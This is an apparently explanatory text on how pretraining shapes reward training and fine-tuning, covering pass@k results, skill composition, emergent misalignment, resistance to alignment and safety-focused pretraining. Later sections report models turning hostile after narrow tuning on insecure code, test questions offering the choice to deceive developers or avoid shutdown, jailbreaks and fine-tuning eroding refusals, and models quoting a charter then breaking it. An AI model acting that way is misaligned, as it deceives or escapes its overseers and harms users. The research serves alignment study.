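In the third case, the model ended up less accurate than in the second, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reward training. They suggest that the larger model used ordinary language rather than code because it had more capacity to solve problems that way. Presumably its accuracy in ordinary language overtook its accuracy in code during training.

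One answer format takes over more completely in training than it would under the best policy for a KL penalty. With a weak penalty, that policy keeps correct answers in their original proportions to one another. If 62 per cent of answers to a problem use one format and are right 20 per cent of the time, while 28 per cent use another and are right 40 per cent of the time, then correct answers in the two formats make up 12.4 and 11.2 per cent of all answers. The best policy would therefore use both formats about equally, but actual training nearly eliminated one of them. A penalty ten times as strong preserved some ordinary-language answers at about the same final accuracy, and removing the penalty made little difference.

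The choice of format accounts for only part of the improvement. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more accurate even though it had only one format to use. Models with one billion weights also improved on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that the reward training had not included. The model trained on all three collections went from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent, and one whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM went from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to classify the mistakes that disappeared, and it classified most as misread questions or faulty logic rather than slips in arithmetic.

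Because the team knew the pretraining data, they could be sure that reward training had not created the formats. With an undisclosed data set, a sudden switch from prose to code might have looked like a new skill. But the experiment also favoured this conclusion, because all three collections came at least partly from the GSM8K training problems, which the team also used for reward training. The models had therefore already seen a great deal of closely related material.

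### Success in one attempt and in a hundred

The usual test of whether tuning adds ability is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a pretrained model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Tuning could raise its first-attempt success rate from 2 to 87 per cent without enabling it to solve anything new.

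Tuning can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve while raising its average score. Suppose that there are two problems, A and B:

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After tuning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many published models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The tuned models did better in a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts before tuning than after. In one of the team's own training runs, first-attempt success on the training problems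 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model's solutions were unusual for the original. They had each model write 16 answers to each of two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tuned model's answers had low perplexity under the original model, comparable to the original's own most typical answers. This suggests that the tuned model used reasoning that the original was already likely to produce, but two problems are a very small sample.

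In one set of experiments, a penalty for moving away from the base model did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. The penalty left first-attempt success about the same but considerably lowered pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. In Zhao and colleagues' work, a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable, so the effect seems to depend on the setting.

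By contrast, fine-tuning a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one let it solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The solutions can supply steps that the smaller model might never have produced itself.

The number of attempts the test allows also matters, because with enough attempts even an untrained language model would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts. "Already in the base model" therefore has to mean that the model can find a solution in a practical number of attempts.

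### Whether reward training adds ability

One objection to these results is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, reward training helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

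Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model and the tuned model each answered 25 such problems correctly. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of them, and the tuned model to 23. On AIME, the counts were five out of six for the base model and four out of six for the tuned one. These samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing probably explains some but not all of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

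Another reply, associated with a 2025 project called ProRL, is that reward training needs to run longer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But reward training can also make a model lose solutions it used to find. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that models lost verified solutions on more questions than they gained them.

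Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit with help from a stronger model. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so the hardest problems contribute least to training. In each round, the team gave the weaker model up to 256 attempts at every problem and picked ten that it barely solved and ten just beyond its reach. The stronger model wrote solutions to these 20, and the weaker model learned from them before reward training continued. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, an impressive gain for so few solutions. Ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The paper's title credits reinforcement learning for the gain, but the stronger model's solutions are a likely source of the new ability.

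A model can also learn to solve new problems by combining things it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training does this by improving simple steps until a long solution becomes possible. For example, suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all of them right is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

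If reward training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right becomes 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The training only selects among steps the model could already take, but it gives the model a new ability to solve whole problems, which it almost never managed before.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found evidence of skill composition in Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses a given set of numbers to reach a target. Reward training helped models solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures they had not practised. The models learned solutions that split the work evenly before solutions that used one long chain of steps, and some long chains remained unreliable.

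*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved chains of three problems 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary reward training. These are average success rates, so they don't show whether the model without this practice could have solved the same chains in more attempts.

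The results were worse when a problem needed a different approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on single mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but it gave no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Training on suitable material before reward training can help with some of these difficulties. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports that adding this phase improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8 per cent for the same amount of computation.

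As of October 2026, researchers still disagree about whether reward training teaches new abilities, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). The evidence that it selects among abilities the base model already has is strong for ordinary training runs on mathematics. The evidence that this is a general limit is weaker, because the experiments on combining skills suggest a plausible way for a model to exceed what its base model could do in practice. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that such training makes no progress if the model never produces a correct answer, but this does not exclude progress through easier problems that the model can sometimes solve.

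### Old features and new ones

A network can reuse what it learned in pretraining without repeating its old behaviour. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied this in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Its output is

f(x) = Σ β_d x_d, with β_d = w_d v_d

where each input x_d is a feature, w_d is its weight in the first layer and v_d its weight in the second. (The full version has two such products for each feature, one for positive and one for negative coefficients.) After pretraining, the team kept the first-layer weights but reset the second layer so that the output was zero. The network therefore started fine-tuning with no behaviour, but with larger first-layer weights on the features it had used before.

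Many different coefficients can fit a small set of fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues proved that gradient descent chooses the set with the lowest total cost, where giving a feature the coefficient z costs

q(z) = (s/4) · [1 − √(1 + u²) + u · arcsinh(u)], with u = 2z/s

The number s differs between features, and a larger s makes a feature cheaper to use:

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β̂/c)²)) + γ²

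Here β̂ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the random starting weights, and γ is the size of the reset second-layer weights. The number λ ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the first layer starts with larger weights than the second.

For example, take c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0. A feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has an s of about 2, while an unused one has an s of 0.004. The penalty for giving each a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning is 0.23 for the old feature and 2.95 for the new one. The network can learn the new feature, but the penalty is about 13 times as large, so it will use old features wherever they fit the data.

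Changing the starting weights alters this preference. With λ = −0.99, the penalty on the new feature is only about 2.4 times the penalty on the old one. With c = 100, the penalties are practically equal and pretraining has no influence. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient when s is small, which favours solutions with few features, and with the square of the coefficient when s is large, which favours solutions that use many.

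Anguita and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| What fine-tuning does | Prefers pretrained features | Prefers few features |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a few features afresh | No | Yes |
| Reuses old features with little change | Yes | No |
| Uses many features, whatever pretraining did | No | No |
| Reuses old features and refines them | Partly | Partly |

No choice of starting weights gives both preferences at full strength, and the best compromise depends on the new task. A strong preference for the old features helps when the task needs all of them, but a more selective network does better when the task needs only a few.

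In this simple network, λ does not affect the solution that pretraining finds, but it does affect what the network learns during fine-tuning. A property of the untrained network can therefore have effects that appear only in fine-tuning.

The team tested the predictions on ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others. As predicted, smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. The results for the early layers didn't always follow the expected order, and the team didn't control how many features the tasks shared. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning uses correct answers instead of rewards. A language model normally keeps its output layer, so tuning starts from its pretrained behaviour as well as its features.

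### Narrow training with broad effects

If fine-tuning reuses features that also serve other purposes, a small change in the training data could affect behaviour far outside the subject of that data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a case of this from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions about unrelated subjects, such as power and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

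Later work produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in three families of models. One version used an adapter of rank one, which leaves a model's weights W unchanged and adds a product of two lists of numbers:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. It detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one fixed direction to its output. An adapter this small can encode very little in the way of new opinions about medicine, power and society, so most of what the bad answers drew on must already have been in the model.

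A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author, and that narrow fine-tuning selects one of them. Suppose that 1 per cent of the authors a model imitates are malicious and write insecure code 90 per cent of the time, while the others do so 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 18. The probability rises from 1 per cent to 15 per cent after one example, 77 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. The model also becomes more likely to produce anything else a malicious author might write, including hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

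In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the internal responses to training questions and to unrelated test questions in similar directions. Both results fit the idea that tuning draws on something already in the model, but neither shows that it is a character.

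Some evidence counts against a wholesale change of character. The fine-tuned models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, which is odd behaviour for a malicious author. Zhang and colleagues also describe the misalignment as uneven across questions. Tuning may instead select a mixture of characters, some of whom refuse some requests, but with enough freedom to choose the mixture, this explanation could fit almost any result.

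The broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to change its answers on that subject and leave the rest alone, whereas a general shift towards bad advice does not depend on the subject. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while keeping better behaviour elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues have studied adding a KL penalty to avoid the broad change. This explanation assumes only that training favours simple changes and that many kinds of bad advice share some features. The model could still be learning a character, since a character could be one such set of features.

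### Returning towards pretrained behaviour

The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in a 2023 paper on the language model LIMA, is that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. The experiments on skill combination and broad misalignment show that this is too simple as a general account. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested a more specific version, that tuned behaviour is easy to undo.

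They first asked whether it is easier to move a model back towards its pretrained state than away from it. They fine-tuned a base model on a data set in three equal parts and saved a copy after each, giving models 1, 2 and 3. They then collected each model's answers to a set of new questions. They trained model 1 on model 2's answers to move it further from the pretrained state, and model 2 on model 1's answers to move it back. They did the same with the other pairs.

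The table shows the training loss for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, comparing models 1 and 3:

| Fine-tuning data | Step back, 3 to 1 | Step forward, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (following instructions) | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.285 | 0.288 |

The step back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three data sets, though some differences were tiny. But the two steps use different answers as targets. If model 1's answers are easier to predict, training on them will give a lower loss without any pull towards the pretrained state. The later models were also made by further training the earlier ones, so a step back returned them to a state they had already been in.

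In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews in one test, safe answers in the other), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster once the bad examples began and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. They interpret the fast fall as a return to pretrained behaviour and the slower phase as resistance to leaving it again.

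The fast fall alone is to be expected, because a model far from the bad examples makes larger errors on them and so receives larger updates. Larger updates less easily explain why models with more good training ended up below the others. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in copies of a small model saved later in pretraining (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

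Ji and colleagues explain these results by treating a language model as a compression program. If the model gives a token probability p, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by compressing the largest data set well.

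Now let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller set of tuning data. When a little new data arrives, the model has to adjust, and its compression of both older sets gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ are inversely proportional to the sizes of the sets:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the tuning data, performance on the tuning data should worsen about 100,000 times as fast as performance on the pretraining data.

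The derivation assumes that the model learns all the data together, so the order makes no difference. Real training happens in stages, and later stages often make a network forget what it learned earlier, which would favour the tuning data over the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data and say that it needs empirical study. The spring formula is therefore better as an intuition about the size of the data sets than as a prediction of how fast a real model will change. (Adding preferences during pretraining would change both their amount and their timing.)

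The bad examples in the second experiment also pushed the models in a chosen direction, so a decline does not necessarily mean that the models were reverting to the base model's behaviour. Studies that Ji and colleagues cite come closer to a fair test, because they continued training safety-tuned models on data with no harmful content. That training could also weaken the models' safety behaviour.

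## Teaching preferences from the start of pretraining

Since later training can weaken behaviour that tuning has added, developers might do better to teach it earlier. Reward alone can't do this, because a language model with random weights almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, combined preferences with ordinary pretraining instead. Their models started from random weights and learned to predict text, but a program scored the text first, and the scores affected what the models learned from it. (Three of the team, Korbak, Perez and Buckley, also wrote the Bayesian account of the KL penalty.)

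### Three tasks and five methods

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The team wanted to reduce three kinds of output:

- offensive language, scored by a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence is to be toxic
- personal information, such as names and phone numbers, which a program counts
- Python code that breaks PEP8, the standard style guide, which another program checks line by line

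Only the toxicity score depends much on human judgement, since its classifier learned from comments that people had rated.

In each case, a higher score R means better text. Ordinary pretraining ignores the score and makes all the text more probable. The five methods differ in how they treat low-scoring text:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Reduction in unwanted output | Loss of capability |
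|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Learn it under a mark meaning "bad" | Large | Small, except in programming |
| Filtering | Discard documents with a low average score and repeat the rest | Large | Large on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Make its tokens less probable | Large for toxicity, small for the code | Depends on the task |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight | Small | Significant |
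| Advantage-weighted regression | Give it less weight if it scores below the model's own estimate | Small | Significant |

Reward-weighted regression multiplies the learning signal from each sentence by exp(R/β). For toxicity, R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, and Korbak and colleagues set β to 1. A sentence that is certainly toxic therefore keeps e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of the weight of a harmless one. The model still learns to write such sentences, which probably explains why the method had so little effect.

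### Conditional training

The most successful method has four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or lines of code, and score each one.
2. Put a special token in front of it, meaning "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it does not. (A random 1 per cent get no mark.)
3. Train the model on all the text, including the marks, with the usual next-token loss.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" mark and stop the model from producing the "bad" one.

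The toxicity threshold was strict enough that only about 5 per cent of sentences counted as good, so "bad" meant little more than "not among the safest".

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfect model would learn for a single sentence x:

π(x | good) = π(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

P(good | x) is 1 if the sentence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The result is the ordinary distribution of text with every sentence below the threshold removed and the probability of each remaining sentence multiplied by the same factor, here about 20. This is the same kind of target as in the example of a model that never swears but is otherwise unchanged.

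Real models only approximate it, but the improvement was large. Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. However, the classifier that marked the training text also judged the output, so the score does not count offensive text that the classifier misses.

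Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would provoke bad output. For toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones. But their scores got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off, and the team warns that such models are not safe in every situation. The models can also still write toxic text, and tend to when given the "bad" mark.

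Conditional training did little harm to general ability. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, conditionally trained models did about as well as ordinary ones, and they were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. They were worse than ordinary models at solving programming problems, where filtering did better. The conditionally trained models' output was also somewhat less varied.

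### Learning without a behavioural baseline

Conditional training works from random weights because the text supplies the correct next token at every position, so the model can learn from sentences it could not yet write.

The mark adds very little information by comparison. A choice between two marks carries at most one bit, and only about 0.3 bits if 5 per cent of sentences are good. To an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each token carries

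log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

so a sentence of 20 tokens carries about 312. Nearly everything the model learns at first is therefore language, and it learns this from "bad" sentences as well as "good" ones. The marks only sort what it learns.

Unlikelihood training shows how little a purely negative signal can teach at this stage. For a token with probability p in a bad sentence, it raises log(1 − p), whose slope is

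∇ log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] · ∇ log p

When p is 1/50,000, the factor in brackets is 0.00002. The model learns almost nothing from bad sentences until it starts to predict them, so at first it has to learn the language from the good ones.

### Compared with later tuning

To find out whether starting early matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of pretraining and switched them to one of the five methods for the rest. None of these models matched conditional training from the beginning. Conditional training throughout led to 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters. The best models that switched halfway had 1.8, and those that switched for the last tenth had 2.3.

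The team suggests that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but admits it has no strong evidence for this. Models that started earlier also trained on more labelled text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Conditional training had a further handicap when it started late, because the marks were new to the model. Its performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter tuning run. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which the team tried but dropped because its results were not competitive.

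Korbak and colleagues doubt that their method could produce a usable assistant from as few examples as later preference tuning can. They expect it to reduce the need for later tuning rather than replace it. The method also requires scoring every sentence in the pretraining data, though a small classifier can do this with fairly little compute and developers can reuse the scores.

### Rewriting harmful text

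Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained larger models, with 1.7 billion weights, on up to 600 billion tokens of text. They rated web pages for harmfulness, rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the risks, and turned the worst ones into moral lessons or conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a warning token through harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to that token.

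After pretraining, all the models received ordinary safety tuning and complied with almost no harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful, and tested them again:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| With refusals as well | 25.1 |
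| With moral lessons as well | 20.0 |
| With warning tokens as well | About 8 |

The safety behaviour largely survived this fine-tuning, whereas the ordinary model lost most of what safety tuning had added. When the team introduced the warning tokens only during tuning, about 30 per cent of the requests succeeded.

Removing all harmful text made matters worse, presumably because the model never learned to recognise it. Developers still filter pretraining data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information, then relying on a separate round of safety tuning to teach the model its principles.

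Starting earlier is not always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), models trained on safe text before receiving the rewritten text, refusals and warnings, which started at 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, although they had seen less of this data. Starting at 20 per cent also worked well after fine-tuning on mathematics. But the search procedure that avoids the warning token worked best when the token was present from the start of pretraining.

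### Text about AI

Pretraining data without scores or marks can also affect a model's behaviour by describing how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on different amounts of such text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between a responsible action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Only some of the questions had matching synthetic documents in the pretraining data.

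| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents (%) | Harmful choices, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the data. Their effect survived fine-tuning on conversations followed by DPO. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered text. The first model lost 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

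Imitation of the documents cannot be the whole explanation, because after tuning, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for tuning to suppress. They also found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their test was a simple choice between two written options, and they did not try reinforcement learning.

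### Early and late versions of the same lesson

Adding the documents late worked nearly as well. A model given them only in the last 1 per cent of its training made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time after tuning, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model given them throughout. This small difference seems to weaken the case for including them from the start, but a more closely matched experiment found a larger one.

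Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about 10 per cent of their documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the preceding text in light of a written constitution, a list of principles for its conduct. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage. Using the same comments for both models separates the effect of timing from that of quantity, which the 2023 experiment did not do.

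With 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the early version made the risky choice in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. With a smaller model and less data, the difference was only about 4 points. The late version resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as well as the early one or better. Most of the early version's advantage in the dilemmas also disappeared when the answers used for tuning were in a different style from the comments.

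Minder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them chose worse in the dilemmas, but those with early comments still chose better than the others. Direct harmful requests succeeded between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent, and early comments gave no clear protection against this. Maini and colleagues' models may have held up better because their pretraining included actual refusals. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data restored the refusals in every model.

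### Tuning that pulls the other way

Fine-tuning on mathematics or chemistry doesn't directly oppose what a model learned earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, on models with up to 110 billion weights. Midtraining uses documents like those in pretraining but comes between pretraining and tuning, so the experiment concerns late additions to a base model, not teaching from random weights. The documents described a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships.

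The team then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two crews later differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But this fell to 13 per cent if 164 of the examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The other examples fitted both rules, so those 164 were the only tuning data that distinguished between them. The model could still describe and endorse the charter about as well as before.

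Other results are mixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that training on documents explaining the desired behaviour improved later fine-tuning at every size it tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects in another Anthropic study persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such effects tended to disappear as models learned to reason.

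In Baines and colleagues' experiments, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples that fitted both rules, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.
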